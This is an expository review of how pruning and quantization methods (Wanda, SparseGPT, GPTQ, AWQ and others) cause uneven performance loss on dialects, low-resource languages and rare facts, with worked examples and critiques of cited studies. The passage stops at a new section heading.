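# What compressed language models forget: unequal loss on underrepresented text after pruning and quantization

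## How language models are pruned and quantized, and how the loss is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Each weight takes up memory and adds computing time, so engineers often shrink a model after training it. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole parts of the model. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each in fewer bits. Either method usually makes the model somewhat worse at prediction, and developers tend to report this loss as a single average over well-edited English. That average may hide larger losses on text that was scarce in the training data, such as dialects, smaller languages, writing about particular groups of people and obscure facts. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some find the largest losses on such text, some find that compression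 barely changes existing gaps, and others find that the effect has no consistent direction.

Language models are routinely compressed. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time of *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022). Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, list Google, Amazon and NVIDIA among the companies whose software uses their quantization method. In *UNICOMP*, a comparison of seven compression techniques, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) count 4-bit weights among the most common settings in research and practice.

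Some developers release models in low-bit form, so users run a compressed model without compressing it themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per weight, which suggests that most weights are stored at around 4 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the download would be 5.6 terabytes.

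### Log-loss and perplexity

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To test it, researchers take a real text, note the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take minus the natural logarithm of each, and average. The result is the log-loss. Perplexity is e raised to that number:

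$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-loss}}$$

Here N is the number of tokens and x_i is the token at position i. Lower log-loss and perplexity are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Suppose a text begins "She moved" and continues "to New Guinea", and the model gives "to" a probability of 0.5, "New" 0.25 and "Guinea" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303. Their average is 1.461, and e to the power 1.461 is 4.31. Loosely, this is the same uncertainty as picking each token from a little over four equally likely candidates.

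Suppose compression lowers the probability of only one token in the passage, "Guinea", from 0.1 to 0.05, perhaps because "York" has become more likely. The token's negative log-probability rises to 2.996, the passage's log-loss to 1.692 and its perplexity to 5.43. The perplexity ratio, which is perplexity after compression divided by perplexity before, is 1.26, and the logarithm of that ratio, 0.231, is the rise in log-loss. If the same change affected one token in a passage of a thousand, the ratio would be only 1.0007, even though the model would be half as likely to predict the correct place.

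### Pruning

Nearly all the weights in a language model belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers, called inputs or activations, and produces another list. It computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding the products, with a separate row of weights for each output. Pruning a layer sets selected weights to zero, and the share set to zero is called the sparsity.

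Magnitude pruning, the oldest rule, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It needs only the weights themselves, and smaller image-recognition networks can lose half their weights this way with little loss of accuracy, but large language models cannot. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed half the weights of OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, by magnitude, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.35 to about 43,000. A model that has collapsed to this degree has lost nearly all ability on every kind of text, so comparisons between kinds tell us little.

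Magnitude pruning removes small weights, but a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a very large input. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that a few input dimensions carry values as much as 20 times larger than the others in models of about 6.7 billion weights and up. Setting those dimensions to zero worsened perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while doing the same to an equal number of random ones worsened it by about 0.1 percent.

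Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, corrects for this. The score of the weight that connects input j to output i is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where the second factor is the norm of the input: square its value at every token of a small sample of text, add up the squares and take the root. That sample is the calibration text. Take two weights in the same row, 0.1 on an input with norm 50 and 0.8 on an input with norm 2. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1. Wanda gives it a score of 5 and the other weight a score of 1.6, and removes the 0.8.

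The procedure takes one pass through the model. At each layer, the program records the input norms, scores the weights, and sets the lowest-scoring share of each output's weights to zero. The next layer then receives its inputs from the layers already pruned. The surviving weights keep their values. On LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, removing half the weights this way raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 7.26, a ratio of 1.28. Magnitude pruning raised it to 17.29.

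SparseGPT removes weights and then repairs the damage. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, a layer can lose the weight on one of them and make up for it by changing the weight on the other. The aim is to keep the layer's output on the calibration text as close as possible to what it was, in squared error. For the removal of a single weight w_m from a row, an old result gives the best adjustment δ of the other weights, and the error ε that remains afterwards:

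$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad H = XX^{\top}$$

The matrix H is computed from the inputs X and records how each pair of inputs varies together over the calibration text. SparseGPT works across the weight matrix from left to right. In each block of 128 columns, it removes the weights with the smallest ε and adjusts the weights to their right to compensate. This extra work gains little at 50% sparsity, where LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score becomes the square of Wanda's if it uses only the size of each input and ignores how inputs vary together.

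The pruning described so far can place zeros anywhere, which is called unstructured sparsity. Ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros, but recent NVIDIA processors can exploit the 2:4 pattern, which requires two zeros in every four consecutive weights. Sun and colleagues measured speedups of about 1.6 times for linear layers and 1.24 times for a whole 7-billion-weight model. This stricter rule reduces accuracy. When Wanda removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights, the model's perplexity was 11.53 with the 2:4 pattern and 7.26 without it.

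Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads (the units that relate one token to another) or layers, leaving a smaller model that runs faster on any machine. It harms the model much more than removing individual weights does, so developers usually retrain the smaller model afterward, often by distillation, in which it learns to reproduce the original model's outputs. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies structured pruning and distillation to a Polish model.

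### Quantization

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Four bits allow only sixteen different values, so quantization to 4 bits means choosing a grid of sixteen points and moving each weight to the nearest one. Lin and colleagues write the rule for N bits as

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

For example, four weights might be −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. The largest absolute value is 0.80, so with N = 4 the step Δ is 0.80 divided by 8, or 0.1. Dividing each weight by the step and rounding gives the integers −8, 3, 1 and 0. The computer stores these integers and the shared step. When it needs the weights, it multiplies each integer by the step and gets −0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the weight that was 0.04 is now zero.

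Replacing the −0.80 with −3.2 increases the step to 0.4. The weight 0.33 then rounds to 0.4, and both 0.12 and 0.04 round to 0. Because one outlier makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its step, many implementations use a separate step for each group of 128 weights.

Plain rounding of this kind works tolerably at 8 bits in smaller models but fails at fewer bits. LLM.int8() makes 8 bits reliable for large models. It stores both weights and activations in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row of inputs and each column of weights. It does the multiplications in 16 bits for the few input dimensions that contain any value above 6, while more than 99.9 percent of the values stay at 8. Memory use falls by about half. For a model with 13 billion weights, Dettmers and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.45 on web text both before and after quantization. Rounding with a single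 scale for each matrix raised it to 19.08.

GPTQ quantizes weights to 4 or 3 bits using the same error correction as SparseGPT, which it predates. It rounds one column of weights at a time, calculates the resulting error in the layer's output on the calibration text, and adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much of that error as possible. Frantar and colleagues found that quantizing OPT-175B to 4 bits with GPTQ raised its perplexity from 8.34 to 8.37, while plain rounding raised it to 10.54. At 3 bits, perplexity was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with plain rounding.

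AWQ protects the weights that multiply large inputs. Lin and colleagues first tried leaving about 1 percent of the weights at 16 bits, chosen by the size of their inputs. That worked, but mixed formats are awkward for hardware, so they found a way to get the benefit while keeping every weight at 4 bits. If the earlier weight of 0.04, which rounded to zero, has a very large input, AWQ can double the weight to 0.08 and halve the input without changing their product. The 0.08 then rounds to 0.1, which with the halved input acts like a weight of 0.05, so the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Too much scaling enlarges the biggest weight in some groups, which makes rounding coarser for the other weights in those groups, so AWQ searches for the scaling factors that change each layer's output least. At 3 bits, OPT-6.7B had a perplexity of 23.54 with plain rounding and 11.39 with AWQ, compared with 10.86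 for the uncompressed model.

### Which methods need calibration text

| Method | What it does | Calibration text in the original work |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | zeroes the smallest weights | none |
| Wanda | zeroes weights with the smallest size times input norm | 128 passages from C4 |
| SparseGPT | zeroes weights and adjusts the rest | 128 passages from C4 |
| Plain rounding | moves each weight to the nearest grid point | none |
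| LLM.int8() | stores most values in 8 bits, outlier inputs in 16 | none |
| GPTQ | rounds weights in turn and adjusts the rest | 128 passages from C4 |
| AWQ | scales up weights on large inputs, then rounds | a small sample of the Pile |

C4 is a large collection of English web pages, and the Pile is a mixed collection that includes scientific abstracts and e-mails. For GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues drew 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens from C4. SparseGPT used the same procedure, and Wanda used exactly the same sample as SparseGPT to make the comparison fair. This choice has since become common practice. The sample contains about 262,000 tokens, while Llama 2, a model on which researchers often test these methods, was trained on 2 trillion.

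The calibration sample can be small because the methods estimate little from it. Wanda needs only one number per input, and with a single passage it still reached a perplexity of 7.66 on LLaMA-7B. But all four calibrated methods rate a weight by its effect on the sample. If a weight's input is near zero on English web pages but large on, say, Yoruba text, a sample of English pages will make the weight seem unimportant. Researchers disagree about whether this explains much of the harm to underrepresented text. One way to test it is to compare these methods with those that use no calibration text.

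### Why WikiText-2 became the usual check, and what it can hide

In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) built WikiText-2 to replace an older test text, the Penn Treebank. The version then in use had no capital letters or punctuation and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words. They wanted text closer to real writing, with rare words such as names left in, so they used Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". The test portion is 60 articles, about 246,000 tokens.

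Compression researchers adopted perplexity because it responds to small amounts of damage and is steadier than scores on question sets. Frantar and Alistarh give an example of how erratic those scores can be. On one word-prediction task, OPT-175B scored 75.59 percent uncompressed and 80.92 percent after 2:4 pruning, although its perplexity had got worse. Using a shared test also lets researchers compare each new method with earlier ones. Von Rad and colleagues observe that much of the literature still relies on WikiText perplexity and multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge.

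An average over the WikiText-2 test set can miss a loss in performance in two ways. First, the affected text may be present but outnumbered. If log-loss rises by 0.5 on 1 percent of the tokens and by 0.02 on the other 99 percent, the average rise is about 0.025, which hides the much larger rise on the 1 percent. Second, the affected text may be missing, which is the greater problem for most purposes here. The test set's sixty polished encyclopedia articles contain little or no dialect and no continuous prose in other languages, and a better averaging method cannot reveal losses on text that was never tested. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, criticized WikiText-2 for this and added books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and other sources to their own tests.

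Multiple-choice tests in English can also miss losses in other languages. Von Rad and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to 4 bits. Its accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in English, barely changed, from 61.38 to 61.36 percent. On a multilingual counterpart, it fell from 56.00 to 49.33 percent. AWQ, also at 4 bits, lost less than two points on the same multilingual test, so the number of bits alone cannot explain the drop. These results cover only one model and one pair of tests, but an engineer who ran only the English exam would have missed the GPTQ version's multilingual loss.

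In its ethics statement, the GPTQ paper calls for a thorough study of how compression affects measures other than the standard ones, particularly bias.

### Four kinds of underrepresented text

Underrepresented text is text that is scarce in the training data. Even before compression, a model usually predicts it less well than the text chosen for comparison, and this difference is the baseline gap. Disproportionate loss means that compression raises log-loss more on the underrepresented text than on the comparison text. A model can have a wide baseline gap without disproportionate loss.

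Four kinds of text count as underrepresented here, and they need different tests. One kind is dialect, such as African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Most AAE words also appear in the standard English that models are trained on, but they often combine differently. Xu and colleagues compared perplexity on tweets in AAE and in White-aligned English, then did the same with books. Such pairs are easy to score, though they may differ in more than dialect.

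Small languages are underrepresented more thoroughly, since the training data contains few examples of their vocabulary, grammar and often their script. Perplexity is hard to compare across languages because a word that is one token in English may be several in another, so researchers often use translated exam questions instead.

Text about particular groups of people can be underrepresented because its subject is rare, even if it is written in standard English. Much of the testing uses question sets such as BBQ, which covers nine social dimensions, including age and religion, and measures how often a model picks the stereotyped answer. This is different from measuring forgetting, because a model might choose stereotypes more often after compression and still predict text about the group as well as before.

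Rare facts can appear in ordinary prose. Researchers rank facts by the popularity of their subject, and call those about well-known subjects head facts and those about obscure ones tail facts. A sentence about a minor composer's birthplace is ordinary biography except for the name of the town, so a compressed model may predict nearly all its tokens as well as before but fail to predict the town. Perplexity over the whole sentence then rises only slightly, as with "Guinea" above, but a question with a single right answer shows the loss in full.

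## The view that compression harms rare material most

A trained network has far more weights than it needs for the common patterns in its data. Researchers who expect compression to harm rare material most think the network uses many of the extra weights for exceptions, such as an unusual photograph or a language with few pages on the web. Compression methods are designed to preserve average performance, which depends little on such exceptions.

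The idea began in image recognition and later spread to language models. Most of the evidence from before 2025 concerns small models that few people still use, but newer work relies on the vocabulary and theory from that earlier research.

### Selective forgetting in image classifiers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify photographs. They pruned by magnitude, gradually during training, until 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the weights were gone. Two networks with different random starting weights will disagree about some images even without compression, so they trained 30 networks at each sparsity and 30 without pruning, and compared the groups.

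They first looked for classes that pruning had affected more than the rest. ImageNet, the largest of their three datasets, has 1,000 classes. For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, to remove the general decline, and tested whether the result differed between the pruned and unpruned populations of networks.

For each image, they then compared the label that the 30 unpruned networks gave most often with the label that the 30 pruned networks gave most often. If the two labels differ, the image is a "pruning identified exemplar", regardless of the image's correct label.

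| Compression (ImageNet) | Overall accuracy | Classes that shifted | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by less than one point, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted relative to the average. Some classes gained, but the losses were larger than the gains. Hooker and colleagues wrote that compression "cannibalizes performance on a small subset of classes" to keep overall accuracy up. Quantization caused this much less than heavy pruning did.

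With 1,000 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 classes would pass by chance, so the 58 for 16-bit weights are probably noise, and the 68 at 30% sparsity may be mostly noise. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network but still produced 2,019 exemplars, so perhaps 2,000 of the exemplars at any setting come from ordinary disagreement between two sets of networks. The class and exemplar counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are well above these levels.

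The exemplars at 90 percent sparsity made up about a tenth of the test images. Unpruned networks correctly classified 39.8 percent of a sample of these exemplars, compared with 76.8 percent of all test images. The definition accounts for part of that gap, because the pruned and unpruned networks label each exemplar differently and cannot both be right. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars. About 44 percent of the exemplars required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the other images. Exemplars were also more likely to show several objects (59 against 40 percent) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20 against 9 percent).

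Hooker and colleagues took this as damage to the "long tail" of infrequent cases. But their volunteers described how difficult the images were, and an image can be difficult because someone mislabeled it. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) measured rarity directly in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They used photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion and chest X-rays, where the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. They pruned in four ways, including removing weights at random, and recorded the sparsity at which the score for each class had fallen by a fifth. More common classes generally withstood more pruning under all four methods, although the strength of the link varied. Random removal gave the same pattern, so a flaw in how one method chooses weights cannot be the whole explanation. Some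 of the rarest classes have few test images (55 in one case), so the result for any single class is uncertain.

### Which errors rise, and for whom

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, asked whether compression moved errors onto particular groups of people. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for sex, age and other attributes, and trained networks to decide whether the person was blond. Blond women make up 14 percent of the training images and blond men only 0.85 percent. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. The errors changed as follows, where a false positive is a person who is not blond but whom the network calls blond:

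| Group | False positives | Blond people missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% | 7.15% → 8.92% |
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% | 2.37% → 2.95% |
| Younger men | 0.81% → 0.86% | 60.45% → 66.02% | 2.28% → 2.47% |
| Older men | 1.12% → 2.25% | 66.87% → 71.53% | 2.50% → 3.73% |

False positives rose by 6 percent for women and by half for men, and they doubled for older men. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression sacrifices performance on rare attributes to preserve overall performance, and they linked the result to the scarcity of blond men in the training set.

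The table supports a narrower conclusion, that compression spread its errors unevenly, but whether men or women lost more depends on which error one counts. The scarce images are those of blond men, and mistakes about them appear in the middle column, where women lost 7.7 percentage points and men lost 5.3. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age is more consistent, with total errors up 36 percent for older people and 21 percent for younger ones.

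*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that uncompressed networks trained on CelebA already exaggerate such biases, and that some of the dataset's labels, such as "pointy nose", are hard even for people to judge.

### A bound on each group's loss

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, tried to explain mathematically why some groups lose more. Write θ for the trained weights, Δ for the change that pruning makes to them, and J_a for the average loss on group a. In a language model J_a would be the log-loss on one kind of text. The quantity to explain is the rise in that loss:

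$$R(a) = J_a(\theta+\Delta) - J_a(\theta)$$

If the change is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the rise from the shape of the loss around θ:

$$R(a) = \Delta^{\top} g_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H_a\,\Delta + O(\lVert\Delta\rVert^3)$$

Here g_a is the gradient, which lists the slope of the group's loss with respect to each weight, and H_a is the Hessian, which records how those slopes change, or in other words the curvature. Two standard inequalities turn this into a ceiling. The product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, and the curvature term cannot exceed half the Hessian's largest eigenvalue λ times the squared length of Δ. Therefore

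$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + O(\lVert\Delta\rVert^3)$$

All groups share the same pruned model, so the length of Δ is the same for each. Any difference between their ceilings comes from the gradient and the curvature, which both tend to be larger for small groups.

The argument about the gradient assumes that training ended at a minimum of the overall loss, where the overall slope is zero. That slope is the average of the groups' slopes, weighted by the number of examples n in each. With two groups,

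$$\frac{n_a}{n}\,g_a + \frac{n_b}{n}\,g_b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert g_b\rVert = \frac{n_a}{n_b}\,\lVert g_a\rVert$$

If group a has 900 examples and group b has 100, then once training has converged, the small group's average gradient is nine times as long as the large group's. The trained weights are close to what suits the large group, and the small group's loss still has a slope at that point.

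Tran and colleagues derived a limit on the curvature λ for a classifier that chooses between two answers. The limit grows with the group's errors and with p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of the answers. That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The curvature can therefore be much sharper for groups that the model is unsure about or often gets wrong, and small groups are often among them.

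In an example with a single weight, the large group's loss has a slope of −0.01 and a curvature of 0.02, and the small group's has a slope of 0.09 and a curvature of 0.06. The weighted slopes cancel, as they should at a minimum. If pruning changes the weight by 2, the bound is 0.01 × 2 + ½ × 0.02 × 4 = 0.06 for the large group and 0.09 × 2 + ½ × 0.06 × 4 = 0.30 for the small group. If these were rises in log-loss, the perplexity ratios would be 1.06 and 1.35.

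The actual changes in loss depend on whether the weight moves up or down. If the weight was −2, setting it to zero moves it up, which raises the loss by 0.02 for the large group and 0.30 for the small one. If the weight was +2, setting it to zero moves it down, which raises the large group's loss by 0.06 but lowers the small group's by 0.06. The average loss over all 1,000 examples rises by 0.048 in both cases, so a developer who checked only the average could not tell them apart.

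The bound therefore allows small groups to lose more than large ones but doesn't guarantee that they will. The prediction is more reliable under heavier compression, because the curvature term grows with the square of the change. If the weight in the example moved down by 6, the small group would lose 0.54 and the large group 0.42, even though the slope still favors the small group.

The gradient argument is also harder to apply to a language model. Its proof covers exactly two groups, whereas a language model learns from many kinds of text. With three groups, the gradients of two large groups can cancel each other while the small group's gradient is zero. A language model's training need not end at a minimum either.

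Tran and colleagues tested the theory on more than 20,000 portraits, using networks that classified ethnicity. As they pruned more, accuracy held steady or rose for faces labeled White, which were 42 percent of the sample, and dropped steeply for those labeled Others, which were 7 percent. In another experiment, which used a smaller network and grouped faces by age, the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 17.9 points at 30% sparsity to 13.4 at 90%. Retraining the pruned network to equalize the groups' losses reduced the gap at 90% to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9 to 47.2 percent.

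### From images to translation

Results about image classes do not automatically carry over to text. A classifier gives one answer per image, and a rare class may depend on features that no other class uses. But text in dialect or on obscure subjects shares most of its words with ordinary text.

Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) ran an early test on language in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*. The title refers to the fact that communities with little data also tend to have little computing power, so the speakers who most need small models have the least text to train them on. They trained networks with 60 million weights to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German, pruning by magnitude during training. The text came from Jehovah's Witnesses magazines. One test set contained the sentences that appeared most often across the collection's African languages, and the other was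 a random sample with more unusual sentences.

Removing up to 80 percent of the weights preserved at least 95 percent of the translation score in every language. When 90 percent or more were removed, scores fell more sharply on the random sentences than on the frequent ones. Ahia and colleagues interpreted this as disproportionate harm to the long tail.

Their other results showed less harm from pruning. People rated 500 pairs of translations from unpruned and 90%-pruned models on a six-point scale. The pruned models' translations scored the same or slightly higher for the three African languages and about a tenth of a point lower for German. On text unlike the training data, such as software manuals, 90%-pruned models trained on 200,000 sentences did better than unpruned ones. Ahia and colleagues suggest that pruning stops a model from memorizing oddities of a narrow collection of religious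 text.

Their figures for German fit that explanation but do not show that pruning harmed the unusual sentences most. Pruning cut the score from 62.0 to 24.9 on training sentences made of rarer words, and from 78.9 to 28.6, a slightly larger proportional drop, on those made of common words. On unseen sentences made of rarer words, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the unpruned one, at 23.1 against 22.4. Something similar may hold for facts in today's models. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu and Semenova (2026) found that compression hurt knowledge of well-known things proportionately more than knowledge of obscure ones.

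*What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested pruned and distilled versions of BERT and similar models, which developers mostly used to classify text. The compressed models did about as well as the originals on ordinary test sets but much worse on adversarial ones, which people write to make models fail. They had fitted the easy examples too closely and did poorly on the hard ones. As with Hooker's photographs, difficulty is only a proxy for rarity here.

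### Quantized models in ten languages

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) compared four multilingual text-generating models from Cohere, with 8 to 103 billion weights, to their quantized versions. In the 103-billion-weight model, a coarse 4-bit method lowered scores by an average of 0.7 percent in languages with the Latin alphabet and 1.9 percent in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Giving each small group of weights its own rounding step reduced the losses to 0.4 and 0.7 percent.

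Marchisio and colleagues compared the losses with the amount of text each language has in mC4, a public collection of web pages, because Cohere had not released its own training data. The amount of text accounted for 24 percent of the variation in loss between languages at 8 bits, and 63 percent under the coarse 4-bit method. This is some of the best evidence that scarcity matters more as compression gets harsher, but it rests on only nine languages, and those with less text did not always lose more. Korean has the least text and lost the most, 2.9 percent, but Arabic lost 1.0 percent and Italian 1.2, although Arabic has only about a third as much text.

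Compression did not always harm English the least. On tasks with an English version, the finer 4-bit method lowered the 103-billion-parameter model's scores by 2.0 percent in English and by an average of 1.5 percent in the other languages. In a 35-billion-parameter model, the losses were 1.2 percent in English and 5.2 percent in the other languages, mostly because mathematics scores fell.

Human judges found much more damage than the automatic tests did, and no divide between scripts. They compared answers from the original and the 4-bit model to 150 demanding prompts, and Marchisio and colleagues measured how far the compressed model's share of wins fell below one half. The drop was 16.6 percent in French, 16.0 in Japanese, 7.4 in English, and 4.6 in both Spanish and Korean. A drop of 16.6 percent means the compressed model won about 42 percent of the comparisons. Chance alone would move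 a share based on 150 prompts by about 4 points either way, so the ranking of the languages is uncertain. The average drop was 10.6 percent for French and Spanish and 10.3 percent for Japanese and Korean, which does not support the idea that the Latin alphabet protects a language.

All ten languages have large bodies of text online. Marchisio and colleagues thought that languages with very little training data probably lose even more, but did not test any.

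### Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi and Bangla

The largest gaps in the recent work appear in perplexity at 3 bits. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that quantizing Qwen2.5-3B, a Chinese model with 3 billion weights, multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic. Log-loss rose by 0.30 in English and 1.47 in Arabic, almost five times as much. A Llama model of similar size showed the same pattern. French and Spanish did only slightly worse than English. The loss is disproportionate, but Arabic, Japanese and Korean differ from English in script and structure as well as in their share of the training data, so rarity may be only part of the reason.

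Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested languages that are scarcer still. The models were small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and of Qwen 3.5, of the kind that people run on phones and laptops. Soualhi used nf4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration text, so an English sample cannot have caused the losses. That leaves open what such a sample would add, which *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) tests by changing its language. The exam questions had ten possible answers each, so guessing would earn 10 percent. Four of the eight languages show the pattern and its limits:

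| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.3% → 52.4% | 49.2% → 44.9% | 35.9% → 30.4% | 13.3% → 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5% → 61.2% | 56.8% → 52.9% | 49.2% → 42.0% | 23.0% → 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 50.3% → 44.9% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 11.1% → 1.2% | 16.3% → 5.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 66.0% → 66.2% | 3.6% → 1.5% | 29.9% → 23.0% | 3.6% → 2.4% |

The larger Gemma model's results support the view most strongly. Its score fell by only 4.8 points in Yoruba and 4.3 in English, but its Yoruba score was much lower to begin with. If we subtract the 10 points that guessing would earn, the model lost about 8 percent of its score in English and Hindi, 18 percent in Swahili and 37 percent in Yoruba. The larger Qwen model lost 7 points in Swahili and none in English.

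Scores below 10 percent cannot support an argument about proportional loss. The larger Qwen model's Hindi score fell by more than half, from 3.6 to 1.5 percent, but 3.6 percent on a ten-way choice is already worse than guessing. The scores are this low because the models often produced something other than an answer letter, according to Soualhi's logs. The smaller Qwen's fall in Swahili from 11.1 to 1.2 percent likewise reflects the form of its answers more than how much Swahili it forgot. Soualhi cites the 3.6 percent in Hindi and Yoruba as collapse under quantization, but that is the uncompressed model's score.

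Where scores are high enough to interpret, scarcity does not fully predict which languages lose most. The larger Gemma lost most in Arabic, 11.4 points, while the smaller lost only 0.7 there. The source of the questions also matters. The larger Qwen lost 1 point on commonsense questions written by Swahili speakers but nearly 12 on a set translated into Swahili. Soualhi guesses that quantization leaves knowledge of Swahili largely intact but damages the model's ability to connect it with what it learned in English.

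The evidence on Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers, is weaker than its headline figure suggests, because only one of the three models tested had a large loss. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) compared the models with their 8-bit versions on five tests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost up to 57 percent of its accuracy. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 2.5 points on one test and less than one point on each of the others, and Qwen2.5-7B was essentially unchanged.

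In that last result, the compressed GPT-OSS fell to the level of guessing, scoring 18.8 percent on questions with five choices and 49.7 percent on questions with two. Quantization may not be the cause. The file that Hossain and colleagues tested has "ShiningValiant3" in its name, unlike the original, so it may be a different model built on GPT-OSS. They also ran no English tests for comparison. They call the idea that Bangla magnifies the damage a hypothesis, and say that confirming it would require using one method and changing only the language.

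### A large model with no measurable harm

The most direct reply to this view is a Norwegian study, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025). It examined the format in which many hobbyists download models. The quantization method for this format gives more bits to the weights that matter most on a sample of text, which is usually in English. Borgersen and Goodwin quantized Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, using samples in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, a language of southern India. They made versions at roughly 4.6, 3.5 and 2.8 bits per weight and tested them all in English and Norwegian.

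Accuracy fell slightly with each reduction in size. The language of the sample made no significant difference, even for Norwegian. On free-form questions, two of the twelve comparisons passed the usual significance threshold, but neither did after correcting for the number of tests. Borgersen and Goodwin concluded that current practice does not disproportionately harm other languages.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment can establish. The significance tests compare a model quantized with Norwegian or Malayalam text against one quantized with English text. They test whether the language of that text matters, but not whether Norwegian lost more than English relative to the original model. Each score rests on about 2,000 questions, so a difference of a point or two could go undetected. Norwegian was also a relatively easy case because, although scarce in the training data, it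 is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet.

Even so, the result counts against the idea that ordinary quantization visibly harms every low-resource language. Model size may explain much of the disagreement. With the same 4-bit method, Marchisio and colleagues measured average losses of 2.8 percent in a 35-billion-weight model and 0.9 percent in a 103-billion-weight model, and Soualhi's smaller models lost more than the larger ones. If rare material depends on surplus weights, larger models should lose less of it because they have more surplus weights. The clearest harm so far is in models with 2 to 4 billion weights quantized to 3 or 4 bits. None of these experiments tested Swahili or Yoruba on a model with 70 billion or more weights.

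## The view that compression keeps a gap that already existed

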